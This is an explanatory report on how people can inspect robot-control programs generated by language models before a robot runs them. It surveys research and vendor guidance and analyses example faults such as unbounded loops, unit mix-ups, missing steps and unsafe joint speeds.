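# Human inspection of robot programs written by language models, before the robot runs them

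## What is a generated robot program, and when can a person check it?

A generated robot program is code that a language model writes to make a robot carry out a request. A person types or speaks a request such as "put the green apple in the white box", the model turns it into a short program, usually in Python, and the robot's computer runs it. The approach is still called "code as policies", after the 2022 paper *Code as Policies* by Liang, Huang and colleagues. Models can also work in other programming languages. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), for example, is a case study of general-purpose models modifying programs in RAPID, a language for industrial robots.

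*Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that write code from images as well as text, classifies a generated robot program as an "executable policy", meaning code whose loops and function calls act on the surroundings. Most of the other code in the survey draws charts or lays out web pages. A faulty robot program is more dangerous than a faulty chart because it can swing an arm through a space where someone is standing.

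Several proposals therefore have a person, the reviewer, inspect the program and decide whether the robot may run it. How much the reviewer can catch depends on how much of the robot's behaviour the program text specifies, so it helps to trace the apple example from the instruction to the robot's motion.

### From a sentence to a moving arm

The apple example comes from *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026), whose system controls a small robot arm called the UR3e. The user's sentence is put into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model also gets information about the scene and a function library, the set of named robot functions that the program may call. The *RoboCritics* library includes `move_to(x,y,z)`, `open_gripper()`, `reduce_speed(time)` and `avoid_collision(object)`. Prompts often contain worked examples too. Liang and colleagues wrote each example as an instruction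 followed by the code that carries it out, and the model followed the same pattern to write code for a new instruction.

For the apple, a model might return four lines like these (the function names are invented for the illustration):

```
for attempt in range(3):
    if not is_inside("green apple", "white box"):
        pick_up("green apple")
        place_in("white box", height=0.10)
```

The first line is a loop, which runs the lines under it three times, so the robot can try again if the apple slips out of the gripper. The second line is a condition. The robot's camera software works out whether the apple is in the box, and the two lines below run only if it is not. Once the apple is in the box, the remaining passes do nothing. The third line is a call, which runs a function from the library. The words and numbers in brackets are parameters, the values that the call passes to the function.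 Here `height=0.10` sets how far above the box the gripper opens. The unit is metres, but a reader has to know that from the library's documentation.

Parameters deserve close attention because the model often picks them itself. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the robot has been moving right at a velocity of 0.1, and the user asks for the same again "but faster, to the left". The model writes -0.2, a number the user never typed. To check it, a reviewer has to know which direction the minus sign means on that robot.

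The four lines control the arm's motors only indirectly. In a library like Kim and colleagues', `pick_up` would break down into several calls to `move_to` and the gripper functions. Each `move_to` call then passes the requested point to an inverse kinematics solver, software that calculates which joint angles put the gripper there. The solver produces a sequence of joint angles over time, which the system sends to the arm.

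### What one readable call leaves out

A call such as `move_to(x, y, z)` is easy to read because it stands for many steps. *ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023), Microsoft's early guidance on the subject, gives the example of a drone on which this call could start motion planning and obstacle avoidance and send the motor commands. The name doesn't show which of these steps the call includes. Kim and colleagues' library has a separate `avoid_collision` function, which suggests that `move_to` alone may not avoid obstacles. Two robots could therefore run the same line and behave differently near the same obstacle.

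*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a test bed for models that write robot programs, compares libraries at different levels of detail. With high-level functions, one model's program for stacking a red cube on a green one needs seven library calls. A newcomer can follow the steps: find both cubes, work out the height of the stack, grasp, move, let go. With low-level functions, a program that checks whether a red cube has left the table, and grasps again if it has not, runs to about a hundred lines, many of which convert camera pixels into positions in the room.

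Even those hundred lines do not show the robot's whole movement. The low-level function `solve_ik` takes a target position, shifts it by 10.7 centimetres to allow for the gripper, and returns seven joint angles. The next call, `move_to_joints`, moves the arm to those angles, but the program does not show the path the elbow takes to get there.

Across the 12 models that Fu and colleagues tested, success rates rose as the functions became more high-level, because the models had less geometry to get right. High-level functions also restricted what a program could express. Designers who want the robot to succeed today therefore have a reason to choose functions that leave the most detail out of the program's text. Low-level functions would put more of the robot's behaviour in the text, but only someone trained in robotics could judge it.

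Kim and colleagues go further, concluding that many safety problems, such as collisions and excessive joint speeds, arise in the robot's motion, where checks on the code cannot catch them. Their software works from an execution trace, a record of a program run. For each time step, the trace contains information that a reviewer with only the code lacks: the joint angles, the position of every segment of the arm and the distances between segments.

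### When a person can step in

Between the model's answer and the robot's ordinary work there are several moments at which someone can look and object.

- The reviewer can read the code, including the parameters, before anything moves.
- The reviewer can read a plain-language summary, a description of the program in ordinary words. A language model usually writes it, so the summary may itself be wrong.
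- The reviewer can watch a simulated dry run, in which a virtual robot runs the program in a virtual scene. Kim and colleagues build their scene from a file of object positions, and a cup that nobody entered in the file will not be there to hit. An augmented-reality preview instead shows the virtual robot, or its path, over the real workspace.
- The real robot can make a slow first run while someone watches. Slow running near people is much older than language models. OSHA (1987), the US workplace-safety agency, cited a recommended ceiling of 250 millimetres a second for sessions in which an operator programs a robot by hand. That is a quarter of the speed at which Kim and colleagues' software starts to warn.
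- Someone can supervise the robot during its work and stop or correct it.

A slow run is riskier than reading the program because it can bring a person close to a robot whose program nobody has tried. An older edition of OSHA's technical manual cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing, repair or adjustment.

Supervision, unlike the other checks, begins when the robot starts work. Fu and colleagues' interface shows users the code, displays the result of each call as the robot carries it out, and lets them type comments between rounds. In one trial, the robot reached for an apple and missed. The user typed "grasped the apple too high", the model changed the program, and the next attempt worked. But this correction came after the arm had gone to the wrong place. The rest of this report is about inspection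 before normal operation, which covers the code, the summary, the virtual runs and the slow first run.

In 2026, we can no longer safely assume that a finished program exists before the robot starts. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) lists systems in which a coding agent can directly use the robot's functions. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. One such agent interprets camera images, writes programs and sends motion commands to real robots.

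*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two agents. The first writes a set of tools, each a complete motion such as picking up an object and placing it, and these are fixed before the test begins. The second looks at the scene after every motion and picks the next tool. On five simulated tasks, two models succeeded in 56% of attempts this way, and in 24% when they wrote the whole program in advance with the same tools. The sample is small, with five attempts per task for each model, and half of the gap comes from a single task, in which the robot swaps blocks. Still, writing the whole program in advance did clearly worse, though it suits a reviewer best because they can read everything before the arm moves. With the two-agent system, a reviewer could read the tools beforehand, but not the order in which the second agent would use them or the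 parameters it would choose.

### Who checks, and for what

The people who check a robot program can be very different. A robot programmer reads code for a living and also knows the machine. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) lists the knowledge this requires beyond ordinary programming, including path planning, kinematics, control theory and computer vision.

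An end user is someone who wants a robot to do work but has no training in programming one. Kim and colleagues have in mind IT specialists, lab technicians and healthcare staff, who know their own field well but not the limits on a robot's motion. Such a person would notice at once if the apple program named the wrong box, but would be unlikely to notice that the arm's elbow will hit a shelf on the way to the right one.

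A busy operator runs machines during production, and a program to approve is one more interruption. The operator may know the workplace better than anyone but have only a minute to check the program. One person can be both an end user and a busy operator, but a study of volunteers who had a quiet hour to check a single program is weak evidence of how well someone would check programs during a shift.

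Every reviewer has to judge whether the program does what the user asked and whether it is safe to run here, with these objects and people around. A reviewer can mostly answer the first question by comparing the program's text with the request. The second depends on facts about the place, most of which are not in the text. For example, the four lines of the apple program would be the same whether or not someone had a hand in the white box.

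OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for the agency's inspectors, describes a robot's movements as predictable only while the workpiece and surroundings stay constant. It also warns about movements so rare that workers do not expect them. The second grasp in the apple program is an example, because the arm attempts it only when the apple has slipped, perhaps just as somebody reaches in to pick it up. The guide adds that even a robot that can lift only 3 kilograms and looks harmless can be part of a very dangerous application.

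### Who did the checking before language models

Robot programming systems left users to check generated programs even before language models were used to write them. Ajaykumar and colleagues collected 107 papers on robot programming for non-specialists, up to June 2020, and kept the 45 that described a working system and reported some form of user evaluation. They found that verifying a program was often the user's job, "even when the program is automatically generated by the system". Those programs were generated by automated planners, which work out a sequence of actions from a goal.

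Some systems gave error messages or prevented certain mistakes, some let the user step through a program one command at a time, and others showed the robot in simulation or augmented reality. At least one system used a generation method that guaranteed a correct program, so users didn't have to verify it by hand. Many designers also built loops and conditions into larger commands so that users didn't have to deal with `while` or `if`. These systems also hid motion planning.

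In many of them, though, users built the program themselves from ready-made actions. They might misjudge what an action would do, but they knew which actions they had chosen and why. The reviewer of a generated program starts without that knowledge and has to infer the reason for each line from the line itself.

The survey gives little indication of how well users checked programs. About 64% of the papers measured how long programming took. Ajaykumar and colleagues cite four examples of evaluations that tested whether people could understand an existing program or debug a faulty one. Most studies were short, often under an hour, and laboratories put participants' safety first. Ajaykumar and colleagues suspect that this made people program less cautiously than they would have elsewhere.

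## Who proposed that people read the programs, and what did they ask for?

In 2022 Liang and colleagues at Google said that one advantage of their robot programs was that people could read them, but they left the safety check to software. In February 2023 Vemprala and colleagues at Microsoft asked for a human check and described where in the process it belongs. Most later instructions, including those from robot makers, are no more specific than Microsoft's.

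### What Google's filter stopped

Liang and colleagues argue for readability in one sentence. They call the generated programs "interpretable" because they are code, and add that this makes the programs easy to modify and reuse. This is reasonable for a programmer who wants to adapt a working program, but the paper has no experiment on whether a reader can find the mistake in a program that doesn't work.

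The safety check is automatic. Before a program runs, software searches it for a few forbidden items:

- An `import` statement loads extra Python modules, including ones that can delete files or open network connections.
- A name that begins with two underscores can give access to Python's internal machinery. For example, `__import__` loads a module without an import statement.
- `exec` and `eval` run a piece of text as code, so a program could use them to assemble a forbidden command out of harmless-looking fragments.

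If the search finds nothing, the system passes the program straight to Python, along with the robot functions it may call. The filter is useful because it helps prevent an oddly worded request from wiping a disk. Liang and colleagues introduce it as a check that the program is "safe to run", but it protects only the computer. A program that drives the arm at ten times the intended speed would pass, because it needs no imports, double underscores or `exec`.

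A reader would also have had trouble getting the whole program before the robot ran it. In this system, a program can call a function that does not exist yet, and the model then writes that function. Some calls also go back to the model during the run. In one example, the robot keeps moving the leftmost block as long as that block is red, and on every pass the program requests new code from the model to work out which block is leftmost.

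Liang and colleagues admit in their closing discussion that they "cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori", that is, before the program runs. This matters because the model can often produce a correct program even when its most likely answer is wrong. In an appendix, they report that their method solved 53% of HumanEval, a standard set of 164 general programming problems, when it used only the model's most likely answer. When the model produced 100 answers per problem, at least one was right for 95.7% of the problems. A programmer with tests can run all 100 answers and keep one that passes. But nobody has written tests for a request that a user has just made, so the robot gets the most likely answer.

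In simulated table-top trials with objects and kinds of request that the prompt had not covered, the robot completed tasks with many steps 80% of the time and tasks that needed spatial precision 62% of the time. Some failures may have had causes outside the program, but a reviewer would still have had many faults to look for.

The paper does ask the engineer who writes the prompt to check the code in its worked examples and remove any bugs, because bugs there made the model's answers unreliable. Liang and colleagues also tried using a model to repair faulty programs, but dropped the idea because the model missed some mistakes and sometimes changed what a function did.

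Liang and Zeng (2022), two of the paper's authors, did mention a human check that November, in brackets in their blog post *Robots That Write Their Own Code*. They warned that the generated programs could cause unintended behaviour in physical hardware "unless manually checked per runtime". Checking "per runtime" is demanding because each new request produces a new program that earlier checks don't cover. Liang and Zeng don't explain how to do the checking. They propose building limits into the functions that the program can use, but add that new combinations of familiar functions need more work. For example, raising the arm and opening the gripper at table height are each harmless, but a program that raises a full glass and then opens the gripper will drop it.

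### Microsoft's four steps

Vemprala and colleagues wanted to change who works with the robot. In their description of existing practice, an engineer is "in the loop", writing code and correcting it. They hoped to replace the engineer with a user "on the loop", who evaluates and supervises what the model produces without writing the code. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The developers define a library of high-level robot functions, with names descriptive enough for the model to follow.
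2. They write a prompt that describes the task and lists the functions the model may use. The prompt can also set constraints.
3. The user evaluates the model's code, "either through direct analysis or through simulation", and tells the model what is wrong with its quality or safety.
4. After as many rounds of revision as it takes, the final code goes onto the robot.

The third step is the human check, but Vemprala and colleagues don't explain in the paper what direct analysis consists of or which faults are common. On the project's web page, they write that the process ends "when the user is happy with the solution". A user could be happy for poor reasons, such as the simulated drone reaching its target once. They do warn on the same page against putting the model's output directly on a robot "without careful analysis", and they encourage people to use simulators first.

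In their conclusion, Vemprala and colleagues argue that nobody should give language models full control of a robot, especially in safety-critical work, because they expect the models to produce a wrong answer sooner or later. They want a person to supervise the quality and safety of the code before the robot runs it, and they leave the methods for testing and verifying the code to later research.

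Elsewhere in the paper, the person on the loop also has to monitor the system and intervene if something unexpected happens. "On the loop" therefore covers both inspection before a run and supervision during it.

### The "potentially non-technical" user

Vemprala and colleagues hope that the user on the loop can be "potentially non-technical". Yet this user is also supposed to judge whether Python code is safe, and their own examples suggest someone with more training. In a simulated inspection of wind turbines, which they present as a case of a possibly non-technical user directing a drone, the user asks the drone to stay 12 metres from a turbine along the X axis, then to fly at 30 degrees below the horizontal in the YZ plane.

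In another example, the model writes a program to steer a drone around obstacles, and the user corrects it twice. The user first says that the drone should face its goal again after each step, which anyone watching the drone could have noticed. The user then says that the program ignores the current yaw (the direction the drone is pointing) when it calculates a step, and that the library has a function called `get_yaw()`. To write that, the user had to read the code and know the library. But the user doesn't mention in either comment that the first draft calculates the drone's heading by subtracting an X coordinate from a Y coordinate.

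Vemprala and colleagues conclude from such conversations that the model can turn ordinary-language feedback into changes to the code, and that this lets non-technical people work with it easily. The conversations support the claim about feedback but are much weaker evidence about inspection, because users can comment only on faults they notice. The paper reports no trial that measured how many faults non-technical users notice.

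The duty and the hope fit together best if the hope is about the future. Vemprala and colleagues call the non-technical user their "goal", while the need for a human on the loop is something they found in their own experiments. The word "or" in the third step also matters, since a user who can't read Python can still watch a simulation. And engineers have not left the process, because somebody has to build the library and write the prompt. The Robot Report, a trade publication, made this point when it covered the paper, calling it a major limitation that an engineer must thoroughly explain the robot's interface to ChatGPT. (Its article also put the user "in the loop", which in Microsoft's scheme is the engineer's place.)

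On this reading, a lay user decides whether the robot did what they wanted, and someone with training decides whether the program is safe. This division is sensible, but Vemprala and colleagues never state it. They write "the user" throughout, so a company could follow all four steps and still leave both decisions to a lay user who can't judge whether the program is safe.

### How later researchers changed the reviewer's job

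*GPT Models Meet Robotic Applications*, which describes a later Microsoft project, lists the lack of a human in the loop among the common shortcomings of earlier systems. But researchers did not agree on what the human should do, and two systems from 2026 differ sharply on this.

Kim and colleagues start from the premise that language models alone cannot ensure safe robot programs, because the models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world. Their system uses software to flag problems in the execution trace and propose fixes, which the user reviews, so it doesn't depend on the user to find the faults. Reviewing a fix is much easier than finding a fault, because the user considers one stated problem and one stated remedy. However, a fault that the software misses may reach the robot without anyone having looked for it.

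*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a system whose safety mechanisms don't include a human reader. A model repeatedly rewrites the program that controls a simulated robot arm. Software checks that each new version compiles and starts properly, and restores the previous working version if it doesn't. Unlike Google's filter of 2022, this software also restricts motion. It limits every requested change of position to a fixed range, and if the program hits an error during a step, the software sends a zero command that stops the arm.

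These restrictions are similar to the limits that Liang and Zeng had suggested. They cap the size of each movement but don't restrict where a series of movements leads, so the arm can still reach the wrong place in small steps.

### What robot makers ask for

Robot makers now offer programming assistants based on language models. A factory that buys one needs to know who may approve a program, what that person should look for and when to reject it. The makers' public pages give some information on qualifications but very little on the other two points, although their manuals may be stricter.

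ABB is the clearest about training. On the product page for its RobotStudio AI Assistant, *Robot Programming Made Faster, Easier, and More Accessible*, the company tells users that they still need "a baseline understanding of robotics" and that the assistant cannot program a robot without their knowledge and input. The page has no instructions for checking the code that the assistant helps to write.

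KUKA's position is less clear. In *The biggest advantage is the time savings*, Götz (2025) interviewed Christian Schletter, who works on simulation at KUKA, about the company's assistant, iiQWorks.Copilot. The assistant is meant to turn a typed request, such as stacking boxes in three layers, into a complete program within minutes. The program is validated with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, before it goes to the robot's controller. Schletter said that users still needed some basic knowledge of robot programming and simulation, but KUKA's product page, *iiQWorks.Copilot*, advertises "intuitive use without prior knowledge". KUKA may have different tasks in mind, since placing a conveyor in a virtual factory takes less knowledge than judging a program, but the page doesn't make that distinction.

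Companies have a commercial reason to keep the required qualifications low. Microsoft's *Democratizing robotics* (2025) presents the KUKA assistant as a response to a growing skills gap. ABB aims its own assistant at smaller businesses that have lacked the expertise to adopt robots. *Industrial Automation*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, makes a similar case for generating industrial control code, because experts in the standard programming languages are becoming harder to find. Those experts are also the people who could check the code, so the businesses with the most to gain from an assistant are the least likely to employ a qualified reviewer.

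The sales argument also includes saving time. Götz reports that KUKA's own staff cut programming time for simple tasks by up to 80%, but doesn't say whether that figure includes time spent checking the programs. If it doesn't, careful review could take up a good part of the time saved.

KUKA advises users to check programs in simulation. In *Artificial intelligence in industrial automation and manufacturing*, the company warns that testing AI-generated code directly on physical controllers "still poses risks", and recommends using a digital twin instead. It also claims that validation in a virtual environment "ensures safety", which is too strong, since a digital twin, like any simulated scene, can be missing an object. On its product page, KUKA says that the assistant runs on the user's computer and not on the robot's controller, so the user can "validate and adjust" the output before deployment.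 The page does not require users to do this or give a criterion for rejecting a program.

The plainest instruction to review the code is in Siemens' *Generative AI Service Terms of Use*, which isn't specific to robots. Siemens tells users to test and review all code carefully for "errors, bugs, and vulnerabilities" (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) before relying on it. That list would suit any software, and it doesn't include checking the arm's speed or who is standing nearby. Siemens also disclaims liability for inaccuracies in the answers, so the instruction does more to settle who is responsible than to help a reviewer find faults.

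Fraunhofer and its partners have been working since January 2025 on benchmarks for reliable AI-generated control code, and were halfway through as of their latest update. Such benchmarks could help a company choose a model, but they would not show a reviewer whether to approve a particular program.

Google's current guide for developers, *Gemini Robotics ER*, describes a model that breaks a request into steps and carries them out by calling the developer's robot functions or running code it has generated. The guide warns that models make mistakes and that robots can cause damage. It makes the developer responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe, but does not ask anyone to read the generated code before it runs.

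Google also wants the model to take over some of the judgement. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* announced a benchmark that tests whether a model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings and asks a person for clarification. Under Microsoft's procedure the user examines every program, whereas in Google's benchmark the model has to recognise when it needs a person's help. Google reports that the new model stopped a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear.

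However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A developer who takes the guidance seriously would therefore put a fence around the robot. A fence protects bystanders even from a fault that no reader of the program would have found, but it doesn't protect whatever the robot is holding.

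## Which dangers can be seen in the text of a program?

Neither Microsoft nor the robot makers give reviewers a list of faults to look for. A reviewer who has only the code can miss a fault that is plain to someone who has also read the library's documentation or is standing next to the robot. The table below therefore sorts faults by what a reviewer needs in order to see them.

| What the reviewer needs | Faults that become visible |
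|---|---|
| The program's text | A loop with no exit; a name that the program never defines |
| The library's documentation | A distance in the wrong unit; a direction with the wrong sign; a velocity that continues after the program has moved on |
| Knowledge of the scene | A person or a shelf in the robot's path; an object that isn't there |
| The motion itself | A joint that turns too fast; an elbow that hits something; a gap that closes on a hand |
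| Knowledge of how the job is done | A missing step, such as turning off a stove |

Missing steps get their own row because they leave no faulty line to find. A reviewer can judge every line correct and still approve a dangerous program. *Guardian* (2025), a paper on detecting robots' failures, similarly lists a missing subtask separately from other planning failures, which are a wrong object, a wrong placement and a wrong order.

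A short program can have faults from several rows at once.

### The apple loop

On the first page of their paper, Liang and colleagues give a robot the instruction "move rightwards until you see the apple". The model's program for it amounts to two lines, paraphrased here:

```
while not camera_sees("apple"):
    set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

The program looks for an apple. If it finds none, it tells the robot to move sideways at 0.1 and looks again.

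A reader who knows a little Python can see from the text alone that this loop ends only when the camera software recognises an apple. The program sets no limit on time or distance. If the software fails to recognise the apple, or if there is no apple, the robot keeps going at 0.1 metres a second, or 6 metres a minute.

That figure is based on metres, but the loop doesn't give a unit. In another of the paper's programs, written for a table-top arm, the model turns "5cm" into 0.05, so that library uses metres. Metres per second is a reasonable guess for the apple loop, but only the documentation could confirm it.

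The sign needs checking too. Here a positive y means right, but in ROS, a widely used set of robot software, it normally means left. The same line would send a robot that follows the ROS convention away from the apple.

The text also doesn't show whether the robot stops once it finds the apple. The loop ends, but no stop command follows it. In some libraries, a velocity command stays in force until another replaces it, so the robot would drive on past the apple or into it. In others, the command expires after a fraction of a second unless the program renews it, so the robot would stop.

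The paper's example is ambiguous about whether velocity commands expire. The user later asks the robot why it stopped moving, which suggests that they do. But an earlier instruction, to move backwards on seeing an orange, produces a single velocity command with no loop around it, and the robot would barely move if that command expired.

A more careful program might look like this:

```
start = now()
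while not camera_sees("apple") and now() - start < 20:
    set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
set_velocity(x=0, y=0, z=0)
```

The program now times out after about 20 seconds, when the robot has moved about 2 metres, and its last line stops the robot with either kind of library. But the program checks the clock only between camera checks, so if `camera_sees` hangs and the library keeps applying the last velocity, the robot keeps moving. Two metres is also too far if there is a staircase 1 metre to the right, and a reviewer must know the room to spot that danger.

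### The stove that stays on

Vemprala and colleagues print a program for making an omelette as an example of good prompting, because the prompt describes each robot function clearly. These are the lines that matter here, in paraphrase and with the steps between them left out:

```
pan_place = locate("pan")
go_to(pan_place)
pick_up("pan")
use("pan")         # put the pan on the stove
...
go_to(pan_place)
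use("oil")         # pour oil into the pan
...
go_to(stove_place)
use("stove")       # turn on the stove
print("Enjoy your omelette!")
```

The robot's last action is to turn on the stove. The program then ends with a message wishing the user a good meal, leaving raw egg in the pan and the heat on. It contains no cooking time and no command to turn the stove off.

A reader needs to know hardly any Python to find this fault. An end user who has cooked an omelette and asks what should happen after the last line may do as well as a programmer. Fixing the fault is harder, because the library has no function for turning things off. According to the prompt, the function for using an item performs "an appropriate action" on it. A second call on the stove might turn it off, turn it up or do nothing, and only the people who built the library would know which.

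The program has another likely fault, which takes closer reading to find. It records the pan's position at the start, puts the pan on the stove, and then goes back to the recorded position to pour the oil and later the eggs. This works if the pan was already on the stove, but if it started on a worktop, the robot pours both onto the worktop. A careful reader can spot the possible fault in the text but would have to see the kitchen to know where the pan started.

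### Numbers that measure different things

In another of Vemprala and colleagues' examples, a robot on a basketball court has to catch a ball. It moves in two dimensions and has a camera that points straight up. In paraphrase, the model's program is:

```
while True:
    ball = find_orange_blob(camera_image())
    if ball is not None:
        robot = get_location()
        move_by_velocity((ball.x - robot.x) * 0.5,
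                         (ball.y - robot.y) * 0.5)
```

`while True` means that the loop never ends, even after a catch. The program also doesn't limit the speed, and the prompt included an instruction to assume that the robot could reach any velocity instantly. If the ball leaves the picture, the program sends no new command, so the robot may stop or keep moving at its last speed, depending on the library.

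The worst fault is in the subtraction, which treats the robot's position and the ball's position as if both were places on the court. The prompt, printed in an appendix to the paper, defines `get_location` as the robot's position on the court, but the ball's position comes from the camera image, so it is in pixels.

Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, the robot is at position (0, 0), and the ball is directly overhead. The robot is already in the right place and should stay there. But the ball appears at the centre of the image, at pixel (320, 240), so the program commands velocities of 160 and 120, a combined speed of 200. If the court's units are metres, that is 200 metres a second. A real robot would go as fast as its motors allowed.

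A reviewer can find this fault by asking what each number measures and reading one line of documentation. Yet Vemprala and colleagues present the program as a success and write that the model used the functions appropriately. The model's explanation, printed below the code, also wrongly states that the robot will move faster as it gets closer to the ball. The robot would slow down, because its speed is proportional to its distance from the ball.

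The drone program that a user corrected twice also has a fault of this kind, which neither correction fixed. The library gives the drone's heading in degrees, but Python's sine and cosine functions take angles in radians, and a full circle is about 6.28 radians. The program passes the heading to these functions without converting it. A heading of 30 degrees is therefore treated as 30 radians, which is the same direction as minus 81 degrees. The drone checks for obstacles in front of it, then flies at 111 degrees to the direction it checked.

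The same program is supposed to turn the drone 30 degrees at a time until the way ahead is clear. However, `set_yaw` sets an absolute heading, and the program always adds 30 to a number it never updates. The drone therefore turns only once. If that direction is also blocked, the drone hovers while the program requests the same heading forever. The comment beside the line reads "rotate 30 degrees at a time", so a reviewer who trusts the comments would approve it.

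### What the scene and the motion add

All these faults leave some trace in the text, but a collision with a shelf may leave none. The best evidence of how much depends on knowing the scene comes from coding agents rather than human reviewers. In *RoboARC*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 simulated puzzles, such as passing a part through a gap barely wider than itself. In one condition, the agents could read the simulator's complete record of the scene and restart as often as they liked. In the other, they had cameras, the robot's own sensors and a single attempt. The best agent solved 86% of the puzzles in the first condition and 43% in the second.

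Some of that gap comes from the chance to practise. To measure the effect of information separately, Wang and colleagues took 15 puzzles that the best agent had solved only with full access, and gave it back one kind of information at a time. The objects' positions raised its success rate by 4 percentage points and the shapes of the parts by 13. Both together raised it by 36 points, from 24% to 60%. These figures don't carry over directly to reviewers, because solving a puzzle is harder than judging someone else's solution. But a reviewer who has only the code usually has neither the positions nor the shapes.

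Even a reviewer who knows the room can't see how fast the joints will turn. Take an arm with two segments, each of length L, joined at an elbow. Let θ be the angle by which the elbow bends away from straight. The distance from shoulder to gripper is then 2L cos(θ/2), and to push the gripper straight outwards at speed v, the elbow has to turn at a rate of

v / (L sin(θ/2)).

The sine approaches zero as the arm straightens, so the rate rises steeply. With segments of 0.4 metres and a gripper speed of 0.1 metres a second, the elbow turns at about 20 degrees a second when it is bent at a right angle, but has to turn at about 328 degrees a second when it is 5 degrees from straight. The elbow itself then swings sideways at about 1.1 metres a second, more than four times the ceiling that OSHA cited for programming a robot by hand, although the speed written in the program is 0.1 throughout.

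Many robots limit their joint speeds, so a real arm might slow down or halt with an error at that point, and the program's text doesn't show which it would do.

Pinch points are just as hard to spot in code. When the same arm pulls its gripper back towards the shoulder, the elbow folds and the gap between the two segments closes. Whether the gap can trap a hand depends on the shape of the arm and where people are standing. Kim and colleagues' software checks the execution trace, rather than the code, for pinch points and fast joints.

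### Which faults models made in 2023 and 2025

The value of reading a program depends on which of these faults models make. In an early count of such faults, *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) asked ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2 to program an arm to pick up a measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put the cylinder back. Each model had ten tries, and none of the 30 programs completed the task.

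Chen and Huang separated errors that appear only when the robot moves from errors that stop Python running the program, such as a missing import. Only five of the 30 programs had an error that Python would report. But 29 had what they called factual errors, mostly numbers invented in place of those in the prompt, and 28 had physical errors, such as steps that ruin the task.

A careful reader could have found some of these. One program gives a 500-millilitre beaker a height of 0.25 and a radius of 0.065. If those are metres, the beaker holds more than 3 litres. Another program has the robot pour, lower the cylinder to the beaker and open the gripper. It then has the robot "return" the cylinder, which it is no longer holding. A reader can see this fault in the text because the gripper opens twice without closing in between.

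Chen and Huang then changed the prompt, repeating the key constraints and adding a function that looked up the objects' dimensions. Factual and physical errors fell from 57 to 5. In their table of results, all 12 programs that still failed had an error that Python would report. Better prompting had removed most of the faults that a person would have had to find, though only for this one task.

Changes to an existing program are easier to review because the reviewer can compare the new version with the old one. Fares and Herbold studied such changes in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, working with a German manufacturer and using 1,720 of its movement routines for ABB robots. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model, to replace a value such as the velocity, add a movement, or reverse the whole routine. The model produced ten versions for each request, and software checked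 each version against the company's rules.

| Change | At least one of ten versions correct | All ten versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a value | 99.4% | 74.1% |
| Add a movement | 92.0% | 39.9% |
| Reverse the routine | 83.7% | 52.9% |

Fares and Herbold measure accuracy by the middle column, which makes sense for a company that has software to pick out a correct version. The last column matters more to someone who receives a single version and has to judge it by reading. For about 60% of the requests to add a movement, at least one of the ten versions was wrong.

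The types of mistake were examined only for requests where all ten versions failed. When replacing a value, the model sometimes changed other values too, often the velocity. When adding a movement, it altered the original instruction or added more instructions than the user had asked for. A reviewer could see all of these changes by comparing the original and modified programs line by line. To judge how much a changed velocity matters, the reviewer would also need to look up its value, because the programs refer to velocities by name, such as `vR7_rapid`, and the number is elsewhere.

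When reversing a routine, the model made most of its mistakes around HOME, the robot's rest position. The company requires an intermediate movement when the robot leaves HOME but not when it returns. The model left out movements that the rule required and added some that it didn't. Someone who didn't know the rule could compare the original and reversed routines without noticing that a movement was missing.

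### What newer models still get wrong

Newer models make far fewer mistakes in geometry. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, counted errors in the calculations that agents wrote while operating simulated robots. The agents had to convert positions between coordinate frames, for example from the camera's to the robot's, and handle quaternions, sets of four numbers that describe an orientation. Software packages differ on the order of the four numbers, so a reader has to know which convention applies.

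Older Qwen models reversed a conversion or mixed up the conventions in 47% to 82% of their calculations. The rate was 8.2% for the newer Qwen3.8-Flash and 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol made no such errors. Newer models still made mistakes about the scene. To locate an object, an agent had to mark the same point on it in pictures from different cameras, and software rejected the result if the marks didn't match. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but the software still rejected 31.5% of its attempts. In such a case, the program can have no errors and still send the gripper to the wrong place.

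*Embodied Turing Machines* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in programs that were complete before the robot moved. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for 42 simulated two-armed tasks, and 70% of attempts succeeded. The paper sorts the failures by the smallest change that would have prevented them. In 62% of the failures, the program was wrong about an object or its contact with the gripper. For example, it identified a dartboard as a headset or let a soft shirt slip out of the gripper.

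Incomplete logic or poor design accounted for another 37%. These faults are visible in the text, but some don't look like faults. One program stopped after a single push although its own check had found a block still out of line, and a reader could notice the missing retry. Another ignored any object below a fixed size and so overlooked a small watch. A reader can see the size limit, but it looks sensible unless the reader knows that objects that small will be on the table.

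The figures are for failed tasks, and none of these papers reports how many of the faults were dangerous. A failed task is often harmless, as when a robot overlooks a watch. Even a robot that completes its task may pass close to someone's face on the way.

Reviewers don't need to spend much time on faults that stop a program from running. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists several in robot code, including references to a drawer that doesn't exist and a call that passes an invented `approach_distance` to a grasping function. Python reports an undefined name or an unknown parameter only when it reaches the line, and the arm may already be holding something by then, but a dry run or a simple automatic check can find many of these errors beforehand.

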